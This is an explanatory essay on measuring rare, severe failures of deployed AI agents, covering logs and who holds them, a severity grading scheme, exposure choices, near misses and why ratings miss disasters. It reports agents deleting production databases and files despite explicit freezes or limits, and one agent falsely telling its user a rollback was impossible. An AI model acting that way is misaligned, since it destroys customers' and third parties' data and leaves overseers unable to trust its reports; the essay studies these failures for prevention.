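# Learning from rare, severe AI agent failures in deployment data

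## What deployed agents do and what records they leave

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, such as by running code, editing files, changing databases, sending messages or calling other online services. On most tasks, agents do roughly what people ask. Occasionally, one causes severe damage, for example by deleting a company's production data, the live data its business runs on. Both the companies that sell agents and those that use them keep records of what the agents do. Whether anyone can use those records to find such failures, estimate how often they happen and correct them depends partly on statistics and partly on who holds which records.

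An invented example will help define the terms. A small firm rents computers and storage from a cloud provider and asks an agent to delete whatever nobody uses. On the 3rd of the month, the agent lists the firm's forty storage volumes, which are virtual disks. It checks which ones are not in use by any running machine, finds six, and deletes them one by one. In its closing message, it reports a saving of about $70 a month. Five of the volumes were junk, but the sixth held the firm's invoices. The billing program that needs this volume connects to it only on the last night of each month, so the program doesn't fail until the 31st.

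Each action an agent takes through a tool is a *tool call*. The agent here made eight: one to list the volumes, one to check them and six to delete. Together they make up one *run*, which is an agent's single attempt at a task. The *vendor* is the company that supplies the model or the agent product, the *customer* is the firm that put the agent to work, and the *hosting platform* is the cloud provider. A *severe failure* is an agent action whose harm is large and hard or impossible to undo. Deleting the invoices was a severe failure even though the agent finished its task. Tom's Hardware reported a similar real case in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

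### The argument from commercial feedback

Some writers expect the market to deal with failures of this kind, because customers abandon agents that behave badly and vendors must make their agents behave well or lose the business. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that people will keep control of AI systems mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They want regulation to reinforce that pressure. An earlier online essay, *Want to win the AGI race?*, extends this argument to AI as capable as people across most tasks. It claims that a company's ability to align such a system, meaning to make it act as intended, could well be what limits its deployment.

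For customer pressure to correct an agent's bad actions, somebody has to notice the action, trace it to the agent rather than to a faulty disk or a careless colleague, and then complain or leave. The vendor also has to learn enough from the complaint to change something. If the customer never notices, the vendor loses no business and can even have an incentive to make the agent less careful. An agent that skips a check finishes sooner than one that stops to ask, so the customer will prefer it until a skipped check would have prevented a failure.

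Narayanan and Kapoor give evidence on both sides. They find that commercial success has gone with safety among self-driving car companies: Waymo leads on both, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was heading for closure. Social media has not followed this pattern, and one reason they give is that harm from a recommendation algorithm is extremely hard to attribute, whereas people can readily trace a crash to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. Regulators, not customers, take away licences, so the car example is weaker evidence for customer pressure than it first appears.

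Agent failures fall on both sides of that divide. The missing invoices resemble a crash only because a program looked for them within the month. If the sixth volume had held old tax records, the firm might have discovered the loss years later and had no reason to connect it to the cleanup that afternoon.

### The records and who holds them

Several kinds of record could link the missing invoices to the agent, and no single party holds them all.

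| Record | Usual holder | What it would contain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | Customer, vendor or both | Eight calls with their times and, in a good log, the identifier of each volume |
| Full transcript of the run | Customer's machine; vendor's servers for a limited time | The instruction, the list of volumes, any written reasoning, the closing message |
| Platform audit log | Hosting platform, with access for the customer | Six deletions and the credentials behind them |
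| Rating | Vendor | Probably a good score, from the 3rd |
| Support ticket | Vendor or hosting platform, whichever the customer writes to | The customer's own account of the loss |
| Refund | Whichever company paid it | An amount and perhaps a reason |
| Restored backup | Customer or hosting platform | The time of the restore, often without the cause |

The richest of these are the logs and transcripts. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe a complete activity log as a record of every input and output of each part of the agent, including the instructions, whatever the agent read from outside, the model's written reasoning and the actions it took. An investigator could use such a log to tell whether the agent misread the list or never asked when each volume was last in use. The log might not show what was on the disk, so they also ask developers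 to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Developers cannot get some of the evidence, such as which accounts and permissions the user gave the agent.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is one example of this division. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, a customer who answers a pop-up asking how a session is going sends Anthropic only a rating. Anthropic then asks separately for the transcript, which is sent only if the customer agrees. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' session data for 30 days, though some large customers have an agreement under which it keeps none. The customer's own machine also keeps a plain-text transcript, by default for 30 days. Routine telemetry, which automatically reports speed, reliability and usage, contains no code or file paths. If the invented firm had used a product on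 these terms, it would have found its loss, 28 days after the run, about two days before both copies of the transcript were deleted.

A complaint can save a log from deletion if it arrives in time and identifies the log. Users who report a problem to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can include a conversation ID. Ezell and colleagues note that this ID lets the company find the matching log. But a firm that thinks its storage caused the problem will report it to the cloud provider, without a conversation ID.

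A log's usefulness also depends on who writes it and how much detail it includes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes a log that the agent keeps of itself from records that other systems keep, such as the server that grants permissions or the gateway through which every email must pass. An agent's action may leave no trace outside the agent's own log. Digital signatures can prove that nobody altered the entries in that log, but only a comparison with an independent record can reveal an event that the agent never wrote down. The paper also examines a draft internet standard for agent authorization whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields would show six deletions but not which volumes were deleted.

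Most agents' logs fall well short of what auditors would want. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file, which lacks the protection an operating system gives its own logs and can be overwritten by a malicious tool. An agent told to free disk space might also delete the file without any malice.

The hosting platform's log is the natural independent record of what an agent did, although it may not distinguish the agent from a person. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, logs the actions agents take through the tool server it runs for them, along with sign-in details that help investigators link calls. According to the AWS security blog, its managed servers mark every resulting call as made by an AI system, but servers that customers run themselves do not add the mark automatically. Without it, a deletion by an agent could look the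 same as one by an engineer with the same credentials.

Guidance on who should do the logging is only now being developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the developer responsible for building logs, and the organisation that deploys the agent responsible for configuring and protecting them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them has to keep the combined record coherent. In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. Zhao and colleagues report that this requirement will take effect in December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle any particular claim about an agent.

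### What one vendor could see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of what a vendor can learn from its own records. It draws on data from Claude Code and from the company's public API, through which thousands of customers connect their own software to Anthropic's Claude models. The API traffic covers a wide range of agents but shows only separate tool calls, while the Claude Code data shows whole sessions from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software work.

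From the API the researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude itself then labelled each one, using the context that came with it, including the standing instructions and the conversation so far. It scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and judged whether the action was reversible, whether a safeguard was present and whether a human was involved. On those labels:

- 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, which is about 8,000 calls in the sample;
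- 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval;
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the calls.

Claude produced the labels, so its errors affect the percentages. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy limits prevented its staff from reading the underlying customer traffic. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the 80% as an upper bound on direct human oversight. Anyone who relies on the figure could overestimate the chance that a person will catch a bad deletion.

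Claude Code users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. By default, the product asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That may be an improvement for a long task that goes wrong slowly, but it helps much less with a delete command, which can finish before anyone has read it.

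In the API data, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds.

These figures don't measure how often agents fail. The 0.8% includes every action that could not be undone, whether or not anyone would have wanted to undo it. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. The figure is closer to a measure of how often a severe failure could happen, but only a rough one, because whether a deletion is reversible depends on backups that may not appear in the call. The method also makes rare events hard to see, because the researchers grouped similar calls and averaged their risk scores. One ruinous deletion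 among thousands of routine ones would barely change its group's average. The researchers also left out groups with too few calls or too few customers.

### Separate calls and unseen consequences

Anthropic identifies two gaps in what it can observe that matter more here than any single percentage. One is that it cannot reliably join separate API requests into a run. The context sent with a request may show what led up to it, but not what followed. In the invented example, the request that deletes the sixth volume would appear in the sample as unrelated to the request four weeks later in which an engineer asks where the invoices went.

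The same gap prevents anyone from converting a share of calls into a share of runs. Suppose every run consisted of 100 tool calls and 0.8% of all calls were irreversible. The share of runs with at least one irreversible call could then be anywhere from 0.8%, if those calls filled entire runs, to 80%, if no run had more than one. The sample of calls isn't enough to determine where in that range the true share falls, which a customer would want to know when deciding how closely to supervise an agent.

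Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it can link the product's requests into sessions. A later study by Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. Sessions on that scale are far more useful for finding failures than isolated calls, but they cover only one vendor's programming tool and leave out the agents that customers build for themselves.

The other gap is what happens after a call leaves Anthropic's systems, where even whole sessions are of limited help. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. Several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests rather than real use. A customer may have a person review the agent's output later, which would make the agent safer than it looks from the API. The vendor may also receive a message that a deletion succeeded but have no way to know that the disk held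 a firm's only copy of its invoices. If the firm did have another copy, it would restore the volume that night, and the vendor would probably never hear of it.

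## Deciding which failures to count and how to grade them

A disaster rate is the number of severe failures divided by the *exposure*, which is the number of runs or tool calls in which such a failure was possible. Analysts should decide how to count both before opening a log. To count failures, they need a rule for what one failure is and how bad it must be to count.

The run is a sensible unit for counting failures. In September 2026, a developer reported that an agent had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. That should count as one failure, and the number of files should affect its severity grade. If every lost file counted as a separate failure, this run would outweigh a year of smaller losses.

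A failure also needs a date, which should be the day the agent acted. In the earlier example, the agent deleted the invoices on the 3rd and the firm noticed on the 31st. The loss should be counted with the runs of the 3rd, because one of those runs caused it. Dating failures this way makes the most recent weeks look safer than they were, because no one has noticed some of their failures yet.

### Four questions about each event

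Two people reading the same log should reach the same grade. One workable scheme has four questions. Three measure harm on a scale from 0 to 2, and the fourth, on authorisation, is answered with a word instead of a number.

**Can anyone undo the harm?** An event scores 0 if ordinary means, such as a backup or a rollback, restore everything. It scores 1 if the restoration is partial, slow, or depends on a recovery method the customer couldn't have counted on. It scores 2 if the data is permanently lost or people can replace it only by redoing the work.

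The command an agent ran is rarely enough to tell whether the damage can be reversed. The CyberSec Guru describes a case in which a Claude Code agent's deletion script ran in the background for four minutes. The agent noticed and tried to kill the process, but the solid-state drive had already physically erased the data. Recovery software could list the filenames but found only zeros where the contents had been. On other hardware, the same script might have left the files recoverable.

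**How much did the action affect?** This score is based on what the customer depended on, not the number of files. Losing something that nobody used scores 0. Losing a whole minor system, or part of an important one, scores 1. Losing a whole system or project that a business or a long piece of work depends on scores 2.

**Did the harm reach third parties?** Third parties are people other than the customer, such as the customer's own clients. A temporary disruption scores 1, and a lasting loss or a leak of their data scores 2.

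**Did anyone authorise the action?** The customer may have *requested* it, *permitted* actions of that kind without asking for this one, or *forbidden* it. The answer affects what needs correcting, but not how much harm was done. The firm with the missing invoices had requested a cleanup and still lost them. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, describes two deletions that needed different corrections. In one, an investor let Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent remove only temporary Office files, but the agent exceeded that explicit limit and deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. In the other, Claude Code chose a reasonable target, a stray folder named "~", but its command erased the user's home directory instead, because the command line reads "~" as that directory.

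A threshold then determines which graded events count as severe failures. Here, an event counts if it scores 2 for the amount affected and at least 1 for lasting harm, or if it scores 2 for third parties. Adding up the scores would work less well, because a small permanent loss could then get the same total as a large one restored from backup in minutes.

### Five reported incidents

The following table sets out five incidents as people reported them.

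| Incident | The agent's task | What the agent did | What came back | Who noticed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build an app, during a freeze on changes | Deleted the live database | The database, through a rollback | The customer, while working with the agent |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine job in a test environment | Deleted the live database and its backups | Apparently everything, about two days later | The founder, who told the host within 10 minutes |
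| Supabase database, July 2026 | Rework a website's comparison pages | Reset all 22 tables | Most of the data | The agent, within minutes |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Refresh a mirror copy of a project | Deleted live files and the project's version history | No recovery reported | The agent, after its script had finished |
| Television edit, October 2026 | Not known | Disputed: perhaps nothing | The raw footage, but not the edit | Not known |

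The evidence for the Replit case comes mainly from posts by Jason Lemkin, a Replit customer who runs a community for software founders. He had told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, but it deleted his database and then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, lists the case among failures with no attacker.

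The failure at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, is more fully documented. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published under the name lifeof_jer. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the copy of his post on Readwise, the company had created and stored an access token for routine work on web domains, without knowing that it could also delete storage. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume with a single request to Railway, the hosting platform. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the request deleted them too, and the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible," according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production*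 (2026).

Later accounts disagree about whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security vendor Cyera, write that the company permanently lost some recent data. But Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and that Cooper told the founder so in a direct message. Railway's own statement is the better evidence, since it held the disks. Crane had said that three months of reservations were gone, which matched what he knew before Railway restored the data. A grade therefore also needs a date. PocketOS would have scored 2 for lasting harm on the first day and 1 by the end of the week.

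An investigator can check the delete request against Railway's log, but there is no such log of why the agent made it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, quotes the agent's "confession" that it deleted the volume to fix a credential mismatch, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution because some of the details came from the chatbot. An agent asked to explain itself afterwards writes a plausible account from whatever is in its context, and that account may not match what produced the command.

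The Supabase case rests on one developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in detail in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer connected a Claude Opus 5 agent directly to the live database of a personal website, hosted on Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for one kind of comparison, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database, so Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from outdated files, and two tables disappeared altogether. A few minutes later, the agent told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other sources supplied most of the lost data.

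The report of 48,000 deleted files also comes from one developer, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that Claude Code could not refresh the mirror with the existing script, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project, which had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files; the developer attributes 7,332 of them to the old mirror and the remaining 48,218 to the live project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the agent had successfully completed most of its other tasks on the same software. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands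 on your machine’* says that the developer's post has since disappeared from Reddit.

The television edit may not belong in the table. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing of an agent. The same day, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) described the AI claims as disputed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated, blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was involved. The season now has to be re-edited from raw footage, and its launch has moved to 2027.

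TV4 has an interest in how the story is told, but its finding comes from an investigation, and the newspaper did not name its sources for the opposing claim. People do sometimes blame an agent for a failure it didn't cause. One developer publicly blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping unsaved changes, then traced the problem to a tool they had built themselves.

With those doubts in mind, the incidents grade as follows.

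| Incident | Lasting harm | Amount affected | Third parties | Authorisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 0 | 2 | 0 | Forbidden | Near miss |
| PocketOS | 1 | 2 | 1 | Forbidden | Severe failure |
| Supabase database | 1 | 1 | 1 | Permitted | Near miss |
| 48,000 files | 2 | 2 | 0 | Permitted | Severe failure, on one person's word |
| Television edit | 2 | 2 | 1 | Not known | Severe loss, but perhaps not an agent's |

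The PocketOS incident still counts as a severe failure even though the data was restored. Mallett reports a 30-hour weekend outage during which rental firms could not reach their bookings, and restoring the data did not undo that disruption. The agent's action counts as forbidden because it reportedly broke a standing rule against taking destructive steps without explicit permission.

Some of these grades are debatable, and changing them changes the total. If confirmation from a party other than the customer is required, only PocketOS counts. Accepting the developer's word about the 48,000 files raises the total to two, and accepting *Aftonbladet*'s sources raises it to three. A lower threshold for the amount affected would add the Supabase database, for a total of four. A vendor has to set its rules before reading the cases, because otherwise it can choose whichever of these totals it likes.

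### Choosing the exposure

Suppose a vendor finds three severe failures in a month, all deletions of a customer's live data. Its agents made 200 million tool calls that month, in 2 million runs of 100 calls each. The agent had permission to delete live data in 20,000 of those runs, and all three failures happened there.

| Exposure | Size | Disaster rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 200,000,000 | 1.5 per 100 million calls |
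| All runs | 2,000,000 | 1.5 per million runs |
| Runs with delete rights on live data | 20,000 | 1.5 per 10,000 runs |

The same three failures give rates that differ by a factor of 10,000. All of these rates are correct, and a vendor could advertise any of them.

Suppose a customer plans 1,000 runs a month with delete rights on live data. The rate for such runs predicts 0.15 failures a month, or about a 14% chance of at least one. The rate for all runs predicts 0.0015 failures, or roughly a 0.15% chance. Counting tool calls instead of runs only changes the unit, so the customer's 100,000 calls a month again give 0.0015. The prediction changes when the exposure leaves out the 1,980,000 runs in which the agent could not have deleted live data.

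Those harmless runs also distort the trend. If the number of runs doubles next month because people start using the agent to summarise documents, and there are again three failures, the rate across all runs halves even though the risk hasn't changed for anyone who grants delete rights.

Rights make a usable exposure because the customer decides, at least in principle, which ones to grant. Narrowing the exposure to runs in which the customer asked for a deletion would leave out the PocketOS run, since nobody asked that agent to delete anything. Narrowing it to runs in which the agent did delete something wouldn't help a customer plan, because the customer can't know beforehand which runs those will be.

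The PocketOS incident also shows how hard it can be to count the runs that had delete rights. Crane did not know what the token allowed. If his firm had listed its runs with delete rights, it would have left this one out, and the failure would have had no matching run in the exposure count. A reliable count has to be based on what the hosting platform would have accepted, rather than on what the customer believed it had granted. Counting is even harder for the vendor, which often cannot see the accounts and permissions behind a run.

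The right exposure also depends on the type of failure. Few runs can reach a company's live database, but a programming agent on a developer's own computer can usually delete at least some local files, so the exposure for a loss like the 48,000 files may be close to all of that product's runs. Dividing both kinds of deletion by the same number of runs would understate the danger to databases.

Even the best of the three rates averages over customers with different safeguards. Some of the 20,000 runs will have had tested backups and an approval step, and others will have had neither. The rate is also based on only three events, so the true rate could be well above or below 1.5 per 10,000.

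### Counting near misses separately

A *near miss* is an action that would have been a severe failure if a block, a backup or luck had not stopped the harm. The Replit case is one, because the agent deleted the project's whole live database and only the rollback kept the loss from being permanent. The Supabase case is another, because without backups and other copies, the site's users would have permanently lost their accounts and reviews. That loss would score 2 for third parties. The site's owner still had to spend time rebuilding it.

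Suppose that in the same 20,000 runs, an approval step stopped 27 further deletions of live data. The agents then attempted 30 disastrous deletions, or 1.5 per 1,000 runs, and the approval step stopped 90% of them. The disaster rate is still 1.5 per 10,000 runs. That rate is the relevant one for a customer with the same safeguard, but a customer without it should plan for something closer to the attempt rate.

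Adding the near misses to the severe failures would hide this difference and make a good safeguard look useless, because a blocked deletion would count the same as a completed one. But if near misses are left out, an improvement to the vendor's approval step would make the agent itself look safer. Severe failures would fall while the agent attempted just as many bad deletions as before, and customers who switch the step off would get no benefit.

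The higher figure assumes that agents behave the same way with and without the approval step, and that all 27 blocked deletions would have done great harm. Somebody has to judge that harm from incomplete evidence. When a person refuses an agent's request to delete a folder, the log shows the same refusal whether they prevented a disaster or just changed their mind about the folder. Near misses that depend on luck are even harder to find, because often nobody notices them.

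A near miss is also more than a warning. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, classifies reports by whether harm has happened. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) counts as an incident because attacks that used agents had already done damage. The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) reports no harm, only a company's concerns about what agents could cause. A blocked deletion falls between the two because it caused no harm, but a specific agent did issue the command, in a run that somebody can look up. The cyberattack entry also poses a problem for a count of agent failures, since an agent that does what an attacker wants has not failed in the sense that matters here.

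### Why public collections cannot give a rate

Cyera's study is one of the larger attempts to gather such cases. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, the security press and discussion threads. They used a Claude model to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They count 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, 188 of them with no outside attacker. Cyera sells data-security products, so it gains from alarm about agents. That is a reason to examine its categories closely, but not to dismiss the cases.

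The three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, and the study doesn't explain how that total relates to 188 or 344. The study also counts three runaway bills of exactly $47,000 as separate incidents, but the identical amounts are a good reason to check whether some of them are reports of the same event.

The cases also vary greatly in severity. The collection includes both the PocketOS case and a user's complaint that Claude Code, told to close one cryptocurrency position, moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital token pegged to the dollar) between two of the user's own accounts. Both involve unauthorised actions, but they would receive very different grades for harm.

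Even a clean list can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs, across all vendors and customers, could have produced the 65 cases of deletion and code destruction that Cyera lists. It is also unknown how many similar cases stayed private. A failure enters a public collection only if someone notices it and blames the agent, and someone is willing to publish it. The 65 cases would represent 650 if one in ten became public, or 6,500 if one in a hundred did. Halamish and Tokarev themselves expect heavy underreporting, particularly of leaked secrets and excessive permissions, and few firms have a legal duty to report.

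The selection favours failures that are hard to miss. A deleted database stops a business within minutes, as it did at PocketOS. Cyera found only 23 cases of what it calls silent integrity failure, such as invented records that pass for real data or faked test results that hide broken code. The low count may mean that these failures are rare or that customers seldom discover them.

The missing denominator matters most when people use a collection to judge a trend or compare vendors. Cyera found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and then a sharp rise from December, which it links to the spread of programming agents. Without the number of exposed runs, the collection can't show whether each run became more or less risky. For example, a tenfold rise in cases would mean half the risk per run if exposed runs grew twentyfold, but five times the risk if they only doubled.

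Comparisons between vendors have the same problem. Claude models powered the agents in three of the five incidents graded above, which could be because they have a higher risk per run or because many people use Claude to write software. Customers who choose a vendor based on headlines may therefore avoid the most popular product even if it isn't the most dangerous.

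## Why success rates and satisfaction scores miss rare disasters

Vendors often judge an agent by averages, such as the share of tasks it completes and its mean user rating. These averages work well for detecting common faults, but a rare and extremely expensive fault may barely change them, even when it makes the agent cost its customers more than it earns them.

### One run in 50,000

Suppose each run of an agent is worth $4 to the customer, but one run in 50,000 destroys data worth $250,000. The expected loss from destroyed data is $250,000 ÷ 50,000, or $5 a run, so customers lose a net $1 a run on average.

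Now suppose that customers rate every run from 1 to 5 and that a disaster turns a 5 into a 1. One disaster in 50,000 runs lowers the mean rating by 4 ÷ 50,000, or 0.00008 points. A mean of 4.5 becomes 4.49992, which most dashboards would still show as 4.50.

The rating scale causes much of the problem. The lowest possible rating is 1, so a customer who lost $250,000 can lower the mean no more than one who hated the agent's tone. In a million runs, the expected 20 disasters would lower the mean as much as 80 users who each took off one point because they disliked a new layout.

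Success rates also miss these disasters. If every disaster counted as a failed run, the success rate would fall by only 0.002 percentage points. It might not fall at all, since the agent may still have finished its task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that standard accuracy scores treat all failures as equal, so they can't distinguish a mostly safe agent from one whose rare failures do irreversible harm. They expect agents that work alone in critical settings to need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. If disasters were the invented agent's only failures, it would succeed on 99.998% of runs and meet all but the strictest of those targets while losing its customers money. Rabanser and colleagues also want evaluators to measure how severe failures are separately from how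 often they happen, which would expose the problem if the evaluation included enough runs.

A vendor might hope that a product comparison test would reveal the difference. In such a test, also known as an A/B test, the vendor randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one, then compares their mean ratings. The standard formula for the number of rated runs each version needs is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

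The true difference between the means is d, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their mean. With the values 1.96 and 0.84, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference and detects a true difference of d 80% of the time. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1 point.

| What the new version changes | Change in the mean rating | Rated runs needed for each version |
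|---|---|---|
| One user in 20 gives a point less | 0.05 | About 6,300 |
| One user in 100 gives a point more | 0.01 | About 157,000 |
| One run in 50,000 ends in disaster | 0.00008 | About 2.45 billion |

If ratings varied only half as much, the last figure would still be about 610 million. The formula also treats every rating as independent. Repeated ratings from the same person provide less information than independent ones, so a real test would need even more ratings.

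With a million rated runs for each version, chance would typically separate the two means by about 0.0014 points, nearly 18 times the effect of the disasters. The test would show a difference about 5% of the time, as often as if the versions were identical. Users of the new version would have lost an expected $5 million over those runs.

The test could even favour the dangerous version. Suppose the new version causes the disasters because it skips a confirmation step, and one user in 100 gives it an extra point for being faster. That raises the mean by 0.01, which is 125 times as much as the disasters lower it. With a million ratings for each version, the improvement would be about seven times the typical chance difference. The vendor would then have strong statistical evidence that users prefer the new version, even though it sometimes loses them money.

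### Who rates, and when

That calculation assumes that everyone rates every run after learning what the agent did. But people often rate an agent before they discover the harm, as the firm with the missing invoices probably would have. If three-quarters of victims rate before they find out, the mean falls by 0.00002 points instead of 0.00008. A vendor could ask again a month later, but fewer customers would probably answer, and some would no longer remember which run the question was about.

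Most users don't leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined nine weeks of use of Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The 372 sampled users had about 6,300 conversations and used the buttons in about 120 of them, or 2%. The invented agent would cause 20 disasters in a million runs. If its users also rated 2% of runs, the expected number of ratings from victims would be 0.4, and there would be a 67% chance that no victim left a rating.

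Victims may be more willing to rate than satisfied customers, which would make the failures easier to detect. If victims were ten times as likely to rate, the vendor would expect four ratings of 1 among its 20,000 or so ratings. The mean would then fall by 0.0008 points, ten times as much as before. But with only 20,000 ratings for each version, the two means would typically differ by about 0.014 × 0.71, or 0.01 points, by chance, so the drop would still be far too small to detect.

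A user's silence is also hard to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of the messages users sent to chatbots, because satisfied users often just end the conversation. A vendor that treats silence as satisfaction will therefore usually be right, but it will make the same assumption about a customer who hasn't yet noticed that their agent deleted the wrong disk.

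Customers who leave distort the average further. Suppose 1,000 customers each make 100 runs a month, and two of them have a disaster. If the other 998 give an average rating of 4.5 and the two victims give 1, the month's average is 4.493. The victims then cancel, and in the next survey the average among the remaining 998 customers is 4.5 again, even though nobody has fixed anything. The vendor's cancellation count includes the two victims, but if 30 customers leave in a normal month, a rise to 32 won't attract much attention.

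### Learning the odds from experience

A customer's own history with the agent has the same weakness as the vendor's average and covers far fewer runs. For a customer who makes 1,000 runs a month, the chance of having no disaster in six months is (1 − 1/50,000)^6,000, or about 89%. Nearly nine in ten such customers would have gained $24,000, but the average across all of them would be a loss of $6,000 each.

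Psychologists have studied how people choose when they have to learn the odds in this way. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students each faced three of six problems, choosing between two gambles in each. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making one choice for real money.

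In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, in the direction expected if people who sampled gave rare events too little weight.

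Small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, and in 78% of the samples, the rare event appeared less often than its true probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

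Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect is psychological. In *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* (2006), Fox and Hadar reanalysed the same data and attributed the result almost entirely to what people happened to sample. In their own replication, 46 students estimated the odds, and their estimates closely matched what they had seen. When Fox and Hadar used those estimates instead of the true odds, the students' choices mostly fit prospect theory, a standard account in which people give small probabilities too much weight.

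Later work supports much of that objection. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, much less than the original 36. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and almost nothing when both options were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, but a gap remained when people's samples closely matched the true odds. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2020) tested four possible causes and found that only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap on their own. It also cites studies in which the gap was reversed.

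The dispute affects what a vendor should do. If customers misjudge the risk only because their own samples contain no disasters, telling them the disaster rate across all customers should correct them. If they also give the risk too little weight after hearing the odds, telling them the rate won't be enough.

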